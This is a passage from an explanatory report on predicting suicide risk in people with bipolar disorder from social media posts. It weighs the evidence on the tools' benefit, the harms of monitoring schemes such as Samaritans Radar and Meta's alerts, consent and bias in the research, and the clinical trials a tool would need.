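An imperfect ranking may still be better than none when extra help is limited. Suppose a service can offer extra follow-up to 30,058 of the 100,000 patients. If it chose them at random, it would reach about 60 of the 200 people who would otherwise die by suicide, compared with 118 if it used the tool. If the follow-up prevented a tenth of those deaths, as an economic model of OxMIS assumed for high-risk care, using the tool would prevent about 12 deaths instead of 6.

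This works only if the people rated low-risk keep the care they already have. If less attention raised their risk by about 14%, 12 more of them would die. Those deaths would cancel the whole benefit, and no one would notice this from the tool's accuracy figures.

The help must also be worth giving to many people who do not need it. Under the example's figures, the tool is the best guide only for help that is worth offering to between 255 and 853 people to reach one who would die. The service should offer help to everyone if it is worth offering to 1,000 people to reach one, while the tool's flags would not justify help worth offering to only 100. Brief follow-up or a safety plan could plausibly fall within the range.

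Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a much stronger tool. Their OxMIS2 has a separate model for bipolar disorder, which had an AUC of 0.77 when they tested it on 30,444 patients in Finland. Using the model was better than treating everyone or treating no one only at lower risk thresholds, and the benefit for bipolar disorder was modest. They suggest using it to direct low-intensity help such as more frequent follow-up. Even among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more, a service would have to evaluate about 50 people for each one who died by suicide. If the predictions had been accurate, that number would have been no more than 20, so the model overestimated the highest risks.

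A high-risk result is more likely to be correct when the outcome is common. Among people who have left hospital after harming themselves, 16% harm themselves again within a year. Spittal and colleagues calculate that, for this group, a high-risk result from a tool with a likelihood ratio of 10, five times that of the tool in the example, would be correct 66% of the time. They still recommend assessing the needs of all these patients instead of ranking them.

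A tool based on posts would also have to improve on the records a service already has. In OxMIS2's bipolar model, a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year tripled the odds of suicide, and past self-harm multiplied them by about 2.5. A clinic can look up both in its records. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their registers lack changing factors such as hopelessness and unstable mood, and posts might supply some of this information. For now, a clinic deciding whom to phone first has better evidence for using its own records than for using posts.

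## How can monitoring and labelling harm people with bipolar disorder?

Social media companies, charities and volunteers already scan posts for signs of suicidality, without the evidence a clinic would need. They did not design these schemes for people with bipolar disorder, but the results show what forecasts for this group could lead to. Police have made unwanted visits after people posted. Some patients also find that monitoring their mood every day makes them dwell on their illness. There is also a fear that a forecast could lead to someone losing a job, insurance or custody of a child, but this has not been documented.

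### How people with bipolar disorder view monitoring

Research on whether patients accept monitoring mostly concerns monitoring they have agreed to. For *How to make online mood-monitoring in bipolar patients a success?* (2021), Geerling, Kelders and colleagues held three focus groups in the Netherlands with eight patients and five professionals. The researchers were planning an app version of the Life Chart, a daily record of mood, sleep, medication and important events.

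Participants valued the chart because it helped them understand the course of the illness and what affects it, but they also described it as stressful and as a constant confrontation with being ill. One said that daily involvement with the illness could become compulsive, and another that monitoring could lead to panic. Some saw the chart as a violation of privacy because caregivers can browse the data. The researchers report that monitoring can also cause self-stigma, in which people apply society's negative beliefs about their condition to themselves.

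This is evidence that the harm occurs, but it doesn't show how often. The study had eight patients and did not measure self-stigma before and after monitoring. It may also have missed some of the people who find monitoring hardest, because the researchers looked for patients who were between episodes, and some who withdrew beforehand were having an episode.

A larger body of research is more favourable to monitoring. *Digital Phenotyping Methods to Measure or Detect Social Behaviour* (Pandey, Azlan and Gillett, 2022) reviewed nine studies that tracked the social behaviour of 474 people with bipolar disorder, for example by counting their phone calls and text messages. Patients described this as supportive and only mildly intrusive, and 73% to 89% kept to the monitoring. But they had all chosen to take part, and people who dislike such tracking are more likely to refuse. Counting messages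 is also less intrusive than reading them.

The Dutch participants wanted to choose what to record, know who could see it and be notified when someone looked. Their other conditions were no hidden data collection, no compulsory use and no link to social media. One participant was afraid of what they might say to other people online when manic or depressed. A tool that reads public posts would break the condition about social media and could easily break the others.

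The participants also wanted the app to connect with their relapse prevention plans, which set out a person's early warning signs and what to do about them. A tool based on posts could work similarly, with the patient switching it on, deciding which posts it could read and naming who should get an alert, such as a partner or a nurse.

Even then, consent would be complicated. Someone who agrees to monitoring while well may switch it off during mania because they feel better than ever. The patient and clinician would need to decide in advance whether the contact should hear about this. Lee and colleagues suggest using their model for patients with "a lack of insight", meaning people who do not recognise that they are ill. These patients might benefit from a warning but are among the least likely to agree to one.

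### Treating everyone with the diagnosis as at risk

Lee and colleagues merged "no risk" into their lowest level of suicidality because people with bipolar disorder have a higher suicide risk than the general population. Their model therefore cannot rate anyone as showing no sign of risk. If someone with the diagnosis writes about a good week at work, the post still counts as an "indicator", though it could count as "no risk" under the grading schemes that the researchers adapted. The grade depends on the writer's diagnosis as well as the post.

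People with bipolar disorder do have a higher risk of suicide, and a "no risk" label could falsely reassure people. But at the rate Lin and colleagues found in Taiwan, more than 99.8% of patients do not die by suicide in a given year. Even posts that describe remission are graded "indicator" at best. Researchers could avoid this by keeping a separate level for posts without any sign of risk and reporting the group's average risk elsewhere.

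A relative or clinician who sees a risk label on every post may start to treat ordinary sadness or enthusiasm as a warning. The person who wrote the posts may do the same, which would resemble the preoccupation that the Dutch participants described. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not study how people react to the labels.

A record of past illness can also count against someone who is now well. When Tseriotou and colleagues gave a language model more of people's earlier posts, its well-being scores became less accurate for those who were doing well.

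### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that offers emotional support, launched a free add-on for Twitter called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up to monitor the accounts they followed. When one of those accounts tweeted certain keywords or phrases, the subscriber received an email with a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend in distress.

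Samaritans Radar scanned people's tweets without notifying them or giving them a chance to consent. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* explains that the charity at first let only organisations ask for an exemption, and extended this to individuals only after complaints. Even then, people could opt out only if they knew about Radar.

Samaritans defended Radar by saying that subscribers could already see the tweets. But a tweet that someone posts at three in the morning to a few followers may reach almost no one, and an email alert makes it more likely to be seen. Critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could use Radar to learn when someone was most vulnerable. Others in the charity sector praised Samaritans for trying something new.

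More than 1,200 people signed a petition against the Samaritans Radar app, according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll*. Some of the most serious objections came from Twitter users with mental health conditions. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It deleted the data and later consulted the public about online support.

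The objections to Radar are well documented, but the predicted harms are not. Users said they would have to censor themselves, but nobody measured whether they tweeted less. The published accounts also don't describe a bully using an alert, though Radar may not have lasted long enough for such a case to become known.

Self-censorship would be a serious loss for people who rely on forums for bipolar disorder. Harvey and colleagues describe research in which people who started a discussion on Reddit generally sounded more positive in their last post than in their first. In another study, long-standing members of an online forum came to advise others. These findings suggest what members could lose if they stopped writing openly, although they do not prove that forums improve people's health, since people may feel better with time anyway. Self-censorship would also leave a forecasting tool with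 fewer honest posts to analyse.

### Meta's suicide alerts

In 2017, Facebook began using pattern recognition to find posts and live videos that might express suicidal thoughts. According to Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, the software analyses both a post and its comments, where friends may be asking whether the writer is all right. Staff then review the post. They can show the writer sources of support or, if they believe the danger is imminent, contact the emergency services, who may visit to check that the writer is safe (a "wellness check").

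The company has published how many times it acted, but the figures count different things.

| Published | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 | Wellness checks in one month that followed automated detection |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 | Wellness checks since 2017 that followed automated detection |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 | Referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025 |

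The first figure comes from Rosen, the second from Facebook (2018) and the third from Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). The third figure averages about 52 referrals a day. It is not limited to posts that software found, so the table cannot show how much automated detection has grown.

These figures don't show how many people were in danger. By November 2018 the count of wellness checks had reached 3,500, but MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that Facebook would not disclose how many were real emergencies or how accurate the system was. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* also notes a lack of public research on the programme's accuracy, scale or effectiveness. Mason Marks, a legal scholar, warned in the MPR News report that the system could discourage frank conversations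 about suicide.

Meta has published one measure of its software's performance. In 2017, reports that the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as other reports. Speed can save a life when the danger is real, but it does not measure how accurate the software is. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, the first version reacted to words that people also use harmlessly, and staff had to filter out the false alarms.

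Some alerts have probably helped. OECD's *Meta AI Suicide Alert Enables Police to Prevent Suicide in Meerut* (2026) records that police in India reached a person in time after an alert about an Instagram post. But the record's summary is AI-generated, and one success cannot show how often Meta's alert programme works. Estimating that would require Meta to publish what responders found at each visit and what happened to the person over the following months.

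The programme is still running and has grown. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes automated detection "in many countries" without listing them. The original launch left out the European Union. In July 2026, Meta also began alerting parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff check each flagged conversation first, and they alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary. It is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers whose conversations with the chatbot suggest they are in imminent danger.

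Monitoring can also affect who sees a person's posts. Meta lets people write about their own suicidal thoughts but tries not to recommend those posts to other users. This may protect some readers, but it may also leave a person who wants support with a smaller audience. Meta gives no figures for either effect.

### Unwanted visits from police

Alerts about suicide risk can go badly wrong. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes a woman who posted song lyrics on Facebook. An acquaintance reported the post as suicidal, and police came to her hotel room and stayed for two hours. She had attempted suicide years earlier but was not struggling that day. In MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015), a Reddit user says he was hospitalised against his will after posting about suicidal thoughts.

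A person misread the post in the first case, and these cases are not evidence of software errors. But software can also misread lyrics, and an automated alert can lead to the same kind of visit. At realistic base rates, most flags would be false alarms, so a programme that sent police in response to every flag would repeat the first case many times.

Fear of such visits can keep people from seeking help. Pattani (2022) reports that social media users warned others against calling 988, the American crisis line, because it might send police without the caller's consent. They were especially worried about forced treatment of LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. One user wanted people to know what could happen after a call so that the "traumatizing system" she had experienced would not surprise them. People who expect a post to lead to police or forced treatment may likewise decide not to write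 it.

A presentation published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists trauma, discrimination, involuntary hospital stays and a higher risk of suicide as possible harms of wellness checks prompted by an internet company. It also notes a lack of data on safety and outcomes, so the list gives reason to study these checks but doesn't measure their effects. Suicide rates are high after psychiatric discharge, but hospitals admit people who are already in danger, so those rates don't show that an involuntary stay adds to the risk.

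An unexpected police visit could harm people with bipolar disorder more than most. Someone in mania may be irritable, frightened or delusional, and the encounter could escalate. Neighbours who see the visit may draw conclusions about the person's health. But someone who resents a visit may still have needed it, so counting complaints would not measure the harm correctly. To measure it, researchers would have to follow both people who got a visit and similar people who got a phone call or a message instead.

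### Volunteers who watch Weibo

In China, a volunteer group called Tree Hole Rescue searches for suicidal messages on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter. A "tree hole" is a place online where people leave their secrets. The largest on Weibo is called "Zou Fan". People with suicidal thoughts go there both to express them and to look for support, according to *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021).

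Huang Zhisheng, an AI researcher in Amsterdam, started the group in 2018. Caixin Global's *Keeping an Ear Open to Weibo's Suicidal Whispers* (2019) describes software that checked 120 pages of comments and a team of about 220 people that included psychiatrists. When the software flags a message, volunteers try to contact the writer. The BBC's *The Chinese suicides prevented by AI from afar* describes a case in which volunteers could not rouse a student who had attempted suicide, so they called the local police, who saved him.

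Some people welcome the contact. The South China Morning Post interviewed a man in his late twenties who lived alone and was moved when a stranger wrote to ask how he was. The stranger was a psychological consultant working with the group, and the two became friends. A private message is far less intrusive than a police visit, and the man could have ignored this one.

The group's claims about lives saved are much harder to assess. In *How a VU professor prevents suicide in China*, de Jong (2020) puts the number of suicides prevented at 1,812 or more in less than two years, or about 90 a month. Knowing that a suicide was prevented requires knowing that the person would otherwise have died, and most people who post suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. The total probably includes many people in distress who would have survived anyway, though some of them may still have benefited from the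 conversation.

A better-documented American scheme has the same difficulty. Medical Xpress' *Crisis intervention program leverages social media to reduce suicide risk* (2024) reports that Safe Social Spaces in Oregon may have helped deter more than 150 suicide attempts by young people in five years. Staff from the non-profit that runs the programme worked on the study with university researchers, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

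Tree Hole's monitoring has also spread beyond the places where people go to write about suicide. RADII's *An AI Rescue Team is Tackling Depression* reports that during the pandemic it began monitoring a group for Covid-19 patients and the comments under the last post of Li Wenliang, a doctor who died of the disease. People there had less reason to expect that anyone would score their messages for suicide risk. Monitoring a forum for bipolar disorder would be an obvious next step, and its members might not expect it either.

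South Korea's government announced in June 2026 that it would use AI around the clock to look for online material that induces self-harm or suicide, and would ask platforms to act on it, according to Digital Today. The plan is aimed at harmful material, not at people in distress, but the software may also flag posts by people describing their own suicidal thoughts, because they use many of the same words.

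### Exposure of a diagnosis, and what it could cost

Anyone who receives an alert from a tool built for people with bipolar disorder learns both that someone may be suicidal and that they have the diagnosis. Many Reddit users write under pseudonyms so that they can discuss their illness without employers or relatives finding out. A service that linked an alert to a real name would remove that protection.

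Models can also suggest a diagnosis that the person has never disclosed or does not know about. *Detecting Bipolar Disorder from Misdiagnosed Major Depressive Disorder with Mood-Aware Multi-Task Learning* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for people whose doctors had first diagnosed depression. This could shorten the long wait for the right diagnosis if the patient consents, but using it without consent could attach a stigmatised label to someone who might not have the disorder. Harvey and colleagues describe another study that predicted mental disorders from what people wrote in ordinary forums before they joined a mental health forum. Its F1 score was only 0.37, which was better than chance, but the model would have mislabelled many people.

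Harvey and colleagues cite a study of tweets about bipolar disorder that gives evidence of the stigma exposure could bring. Of the tweets that showed either stigma or support, 65% were stigmatising. They contrast this with 4.3% for tweets about mental health in general, but the two percentages may not be comparable, because the 65% leaves out the tweets that showed neither attitude, which were most of the 67,393 tweets about bipolar disorder. Stigmatising tweets made up 7% of that total, which is still higher than 4.3% but by much less.

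Researchers have suggested that insurers could misuse predictions made from posts. An employer could do the same when choosing whom to hire, and a parent in a custody dispute could present a risk score or a police visit as evidence against the other parent. None of the accounts of Radar, Meta's programme or Tree Hole documents harms of this kind, but cases could go unreported because a person who is refused a job or an insurance policy may never learn why. According to the National Academies' presentation, the main American health privacy law does not cover companies that predict suicide risk from social media.

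### Research on public posts without consent

Lee and colleagues justify studying people without their consent by pointing out that Reddit's privacy policy lets others copy posts, and that widely accepted research guidelines allow the use of such posts without explicit consent if the writers stay anonymous. They write that the university's ethics board reviewed and approved the study, but on the dataset's page, Lee, Son and colleagues describe the board's decision as an exemption from review.

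There are some good reasons not to ask users for consent. Hundreds of pseudonymous users, some of whom left Reddit years ago, would be hard to reach, and those who replied might differ from those who did not. An unexpected message about suicidality could also upset people. But a person who accepts a website's terms has not necessarily agreed to let strangers grade their posts for suicide risk. Harvey and colleagues cite guidance from the British Psychological Society that researchers should obtain consent unless they can reasonably argue that the data is in the public domain. Someone asking for help in a small forum may think of it as a private conversation, even though anyone can read it.

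Quoting posts can also expose the people who wrote them. If a paper quotes a post word for word, even without a name, a reader can type the sentence into a search engine and find the original and the writer's username. The username leads to everything else the person has posted under it, which may include their town, job or family circumstances. Lee and colleagues removed identifying details from their data, but they printed sample posts and did not report rewording them. Of the 35 studies that Harvey and colleagues reviewed, only three reported paraphrasing or withholding excerpts, and 14 did not mention ethics. The more recent studies discussed ethics more often and more thoroughly.

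Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States*, identify a gap between ethics committees and social media research. For example, when an ethics board exempts a study from review, it considers whether the data is public and identifiable, but much of the possible harm comes from what others do with the finished model. A tool built from exempt data can still lead to an unwanted visit or expose a diagnosis.

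Researchers can reduce the risk by restricting access. Lee and colleagues require applicants to have ethical approval and to explain how they will keep the data secure. The University of Maryland, which holds another collection of Reddit posts about suicidality, warns that such data needs particular care even after a board has approved sharing it and researchers have removed identifying details. Other collections have looser conditions. People can apply for *Reddit SuicideWatch and Mental Health Collection* (2021), which contains 54,412 posts, from an institutional email address. The creator of *Suicidal Ideation Detection Reddit Dataset* put 15,477 posts online to help anyone looking for such data. Restricting access to one collection therefore doesn't protect the posts in others, and deleting a post from Reddit doesn't remove it from existing copies.

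Some researchers have shown that getting consent is practical. Ophir and colleagues asked adults to share their Facebook posts, and people who had survived suicide attempts donated their tweets for the 2021 CLPsych task. These samples are smaller and less typical than a collection of public posts, but the participants knew what the research was about.

### Who bears the errors

Harvey and colleagues found that 34 of the 35 studies used English text and the other used Norwegian. In their wider review, *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020) counted 75 studies, including 54 in English, 14 in Chinese and four in Japanese. They found no study that adjusted its data to make the sample representative of a population.

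A good overall score can hide poor results for a minority. Suppose 90% of the people with suicidal posts in a test dataset write in American English, and a model finds 70% of them but only 30% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity would be 66%, and readers would not see the gap unless the researchers reported each group separately.

Error rates may differ between men and women. About two-thirds of adult Reddit users in the United States are men, but Jagfeld and colleagues estimated that slightly more than half of the users who report a bipolar diagnosis are women. A model trained on Reddit users in general might therefore work less well for this group. Another study in Harvey and colleagues' review found that women with bipolar disorder tended to write about themselves in the present tense and men in the past. A model that relied on tense could give different scores to a man and a woman in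 the same state. These findings do not show how much error rates differ.

There is even less evidence about ethnicity. Harvey and colleagues' review gives no error rates by ethnic group, and Lee and colleagues do not report the ethnicity of the people they studied. Reddit profiles do not normally include ethnicity, and guessing it from posts would create another sensitive label that could be wrong. Researchers could instead ask consenting participants for their ethnicity.

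Critics of Meta's programme argue that it does not account for racism against Black people in the United States when it sends police to someone's home. Even if Black and white users were equally likely to get a false alarm, the police visit that followed could be more dangerous for a Black user.

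## What testing and legal approval would a clinical tool need?

Before a clinic used forecasts based on posts, it would need evidence that they predict suicide attempts or deaths, that they add to what staff already know, and that patients do better when staff act on them. Researchers have published no such evidence for a tool built for people with bipolar disorder. Collecting it would take thousands of consenting patients. The developers would also have to comply with medical device and privacy law and, if the tool used Reddit posts, with Reddit's terms.

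### The sequence of tests

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, set out a path for medical AI similar to the one for new drugs. It starts with tests on stored data, followed by a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the results, then small-scale live use, a large comparative trial and monitoring after release. The table adapts this path to a tool that analyses social media posts. The reasons for failure in the table are judgements, not official limits, and developers should set exact figures before they see any results.

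| Stage | What the developers do | What would fail the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Name the patients, the user, the forecast window and the response to an alert | Nobody is responsible for acting on a result |
| Patients | Recruit consenting people with clinically assessed bipolar disorder | Those who agree and post enough differ too much from the clinic's other patients |
| Outcome | Take deaths and attempts from records | The only outcome is a later post |
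| External validation | Run the finished model on another platform and a later period | It ranks patients little better than chance |
| Calibration | Compare predicted risks with observed rates | The errors would change who gets help, even after a correction |
| Comparison | Test it against OxMIS, daily self-report and clinicians | Posts add nothing useful to the other three |
| Silent trial | Run it live but hide the results | Posts arrive too late, or alerts outnumber what staff can handle |
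| Randomised trial | Compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool | Attempts do not fall, or harms outweigh the benefit |
| Monitoring | Keep measuring accuracy and harm | Performance falls and nobody can switch the tool off |

A tool's stated use has to be specific enough to test. For example, a tool might cover adults at a mood disorders clinic who have agreed to share their posts, and estimate each month their chance of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. A nurse would then have two working days to phone everyone whose estimated risk was above a set level. "Helps to identify people at risk" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify an outcome, period or response.

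Consent would also affect the test, since the Dutch patients who discussed mood monitoring wanted to choose what to record and who could see it. People who decline may differ from those who agree, so the developers should compare the two groups using any anonymous records the clinic can lawfully provide.

Death registers cover nearly everyone, but health records miss attempts that never led to care. Researchers could also interview participants regularly to find these attempts, and report the attempts from each source separately. Whoever decides whether an event was a suicide attempt should not see the tool's forecast, because it could influence the decision in doubtful cases.

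### How many patients a test needs

The size of a validation study depends mainly on how common the outcome is. At a rate of 200 suicide deaths per 100,000 person-years, researchers would need 50,000 person-years of follow-up to expect 100 deaths. Attempts are more common, so at the 1.26% a year that Tondo and Baldessarini found in Sardinia, researchers would need about 7,900 person-years to expect 100 attempts.

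| Outcome | Yearly rate | Person-years for 100 events | Person-years for 200 events | Expected in a year among Lee and colleagues' 818 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 0.20% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 |
| Suicide attempt | 1.26% | 7,900 | 15,900 | 10 |

Even if Lee and colleagues had followed all 818 people for a year, they could not have measured how well their model predicts deaths.

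The figure of 100 is a rule of thumb. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that simulation studies support at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it for estimating the AUC. A calibration plot needs at least 200 of each. To show the danger of small studies, they simulated 100 studies of a model whose predictions were exactly right, with 100 people and about 43 events in each. Among people with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from zero to about 30% across the studies, so a researcher with only one of them could easily conclude that the model was badly wrong.

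Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size from the precision a study needs, because the right number also depends on the model and the setting. They recommend a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1 for the AUC. By their formula, testing a model with a true AUC of 0.70 would require about 105 attempts at the Sardinian rate. With 100 attempts, the interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.75, so the rule of thumb works fairly well here.

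A sample with 100 suicide attempts works less well for other measures. Even if a model predicted the total number of attempts correctly, the study could find anywhere from 18% fewer to 22% more than predicted. An estimated sensitivity of 59% would have a confidence interval of roughly 49% to 69%. To measure sensitivity separately for men and women with the same precision, researchers would need about 100 attempts in each group.

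These totals also assume that the tool can assess everyone. If only 97 of every 250 patients had recent posts, as in the 2021 CLPsych data, researchers would need about 20,500 person-years to record 100 attempts by people the tool could assess. They should count attempts by the other patients as ones the tool could not have predicted, because a clinic would still have to care for those patients.

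### What the reporting and bias standards would ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. For this tool, the paper would have to name the intended users and the tool's place in care, define the outcome and forecast window, and justify the sample size. If people graded posts, it would have to give the graders' qualifications and demographics. It would have to explain how the researchers handled missing data, such as a month without posts, and what a clinic should do when a patient has posted too little. It would have to report performance with confidence intervals and give separate results for important groups.

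The checklist covers only how a study is reported, so a weak study could satisfy it by describing its weaknesses honestly. Collins and colleagues also write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A model can work in one place or period and fail in another, so a good result on Twitter posts from 2026 would not show how well the tool would work on Reddit in 2030.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions that reviewers can use to judge whether a study's results are trustworthy. Sixteen are about how researchers built the model, and 18 are about how they tested it. The table applies some of them to Lee and colleagues' study as if it were evidence for a clinical tool.

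| Question, in brief | Lee and colleagues' study |
|---|---|
| Do the people studied represent the intended patients? | Reddit users who reported a diagnosis and had at least three posts in the observation window |
| Did the assessors judge outcomes without using the predictors? | The same team graded the earlier posts and the later ones |
| Did the analysis handle missing data properly? | The paper does not explain months without posts |
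| If the researchers corrected for rare outcomes, did they then recalibrate? | They repeated rare examples in training and report no recalibration |
| Did they keep training and test data apart? | Yes, by keeping each person's sequences together |
| Did they assess calibration, ranking and net benefit? | They report precision, recall and F1 instead |

Lee and colleagues were not testing a clinical tool, and they separated training and test data more carefully than much of the field does. García-Martínez and colleagues applied the same questions to 18 models that use social media and judged the analysis to be at high risk of bias in 11.

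These standards cover medical prediction in general. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) has a taskforce on AI. According to IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, the taskforce's work includes guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies.

### Whether posts add anything

A fair comparison would use the same patients throughout. Researchers would calculate each patient's OxMIS score, ask the patient to answer short daily surveys, and record the clinician's estimate of risk before running the tool. They would then test whether adding the posts improves predictions based on all of this information.

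The researchers should also look separately at days when patients did not answer the survey. If posts improved prediction only on those days, that would support checking posts only when a patient misses a survey, rather than monitoring everyone.

An improvement in AUC does not show whether the tool leads to better decisions. Net benefit does this by setting the people a tool correctly flags against its false alarms, using a weight that depends on how readily the clinic would offer help:

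net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the threshold, the lowest risk at which help is worth offering. Suppose a clinic considers a phone call worthwhile for anyone with at least a 2% chance of a suicide attempt in the next year. It accepts up to 49 unneeded calls for each needed one, so it treats the harm of a false alarm as 1/49 of the benefit of a true alarm.

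Suppose that 126 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide within a year, and that flagging everyone above the 2% threshold gives a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 70%, the figures OxMIS achieved for deaths in Finland.

| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call everyone | 126 | 9,874 | −76 |
| Call the patients the tool flags | 74 | 2,962 | 14 |

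The tool's net benefit equals that of finding 14 people who will attempt suicide and making no unneeded calls. How many attempts the tool prevents also depends on how often the calls work.

The net benefit depends on how staff respond to a flag. If they responded with something so intrusive that only a risk above 5% justified it, each false alarm would count for 1/19. The net benefit would then be −82, and the clinic would do better to ignore the tool. A tool based on posts would also have to beat the other methods as well as a policy of calling nobody. If OxMIS alone scored 14 and OxMIS with posts scored 16, the posts would add only two per 10,000. The clinic would have to decide whether that gain justified reading thousands of people's posts, because the formula does not include lost privacy.

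### A silent trial and the first live use

Stored data cannot show whether a tool will work in routine use. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, silent evaluation also tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts make a system impractical. This tool could lose inputs if a platform cut off access or a patient deleted a post before the software collected it. If it flagged 30% of a clinic's 5,000 patients every month, the clinic would get 1,500 alerts a month, or about 70 each working day.

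A silent trial also measures accuracy more reliably than live use. In live use, staff may respond to a correct warning and prevent a suicide attempt, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

Hiding the results is harder to justify for suicide than for most illnesses, because a patient might write about an immediate plan while researchers are collecting posts that nobody is supposed to act on. The team could keep the model's scores sealed until follow-up ended, but it would need a separate rule for explicit statements of danger and would have to tell patients whether anyone was reading their posts. Such a rule would make the trial slightly less silent, but that seems acceptable.

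Developers have little official guidance on these choices. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines and that researchers run them in very different ways. Some trials measured things that were not clinically useful. A project called CANAIRI is now developing guidance.

After a successful silent trial, a few clinicians could begin to use the results. Vasey and colleagues' checklist for this stage, DECIDE-AI, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. It treats both clinicians and patients as study participants. Researchers would report how they trained the nurses, how often a nurse disagreed with the tool and why, and whether anyone changed their mind after seeing a result. They would also report errors and any harm, including indirect harm, such as a patient no longer posting after an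 unwelcome call.

DECIDE-AI has no item on whether users can interpret a model's output, because the experts who wrote it found no generally accepted way to measure this. Developers who offer attention weights as an explanation would therefore have to design their own test, such as whether nurses who see the weights catch more wrong forecasts than nurses who don't.

### What could follow an alert

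A forecast can prevent suicide only if it leads to an effective intervention. Safety planning is a plausible choice because it is brief and most patients could safely receive it. The plan lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer.

*Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley et al., 2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients in emergency departments for American veterans. Over six months, 3.0% of patients in departments that offered a safety plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% in departments that gave their usual care. The researchers did not assign patients or hospitals at random, so other differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. The study also cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

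Some randomised evidence supports follow-up contact on its own. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001), Motto and Bostrom studied 843 people who had declined or stopped treatment after a psychiatric hospital stay. They sent short, caring letters to roughly half of these people for five years. Fewer people in that group died by suicide, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first two years.

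The trial most similar to a software alert had less encouraging results. Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training vs Usual Care*, randomised 18,882 American outpatients whose answers to a routine questionnaire showed frequent suicidal thoughts. Offering care management, with regular outreach, did not significantly change the rate of self-harm. The rate was 29% higher among people offered a brief online course in coping skills than among those given usual care. Developers therefore should not assume that a reasonable offer of help after a risk flag will be useful, because it can fail or even do harm.

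These trials did not select people for bipolar disorder. Lithium has the most evidence of any treatment in this group, but the observational and randomised results differ. Waszak, Opalko and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine*, describe a Swedish study of 51,535 patients with bipolar disorder, who had 14% fewer suicide-related events while on lithium than while off it. This difference could overstate lithium's protective effect, since patients may stop taking it because they are becoming ill, and those who take it see clinicians more often for blood tests.

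In a randomised trial among American veterans with bipolar disorder or major depression, 25.5% of those given lithium had another suicide-related event, compared with 23.5% of those given placebo (hazard ratio 1.10), showing no sign of a benefit. Among the 17% who followed the treatment plan, the rates were 18.8% with lithium and 24.3% with placebo. But these people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this comparison loses much of the protection that randomisation gives.

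Tondo and Baldessarini's pooled analysis found that lithium roughly halved the odds of a suicide or an attempt, but it counts only four events from the veterans' trial, one with lithium and three with placebo. About a quarter of that trial's roughly 500 participants had a suicide-related event. That is roughly 120 people, more than twice the 50 events in all 13 pooled trials. The veterans' trial used a broader outcome, which included hospital stays to prevent suicide, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the pooled result should not be taken as settling the question.

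Lithium is still a reasonable long-term treatment for bipolar disorder, but a one-month forecast is a poor reason to start it in a hurry. The period after stopping lithium may matter more. Tondo and Baldessarini report that suicidal acts became 20 times as frequent in the months after patients stopped long-term lithium, and that the early risk was twice as high when they stopped within two weeks as when they stopped more slowly. A patient's post about stopping lithium could therefore be more useful to a clinician than a risk score.

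Ketamine acts on a timescale closer to that of an alert. Waszak and colleagues report that it can reduce suicidal thoughts within hours, for up to a week, but Tondo and Baldessarini say its effect on suicidal behaviour is unknown.

### The size of a randomised trial

*AI as an intervention* argues for judging medical AI by what happens to patients. A trial of this tool would use suicide attempts as its main outcome and would have to be very large.

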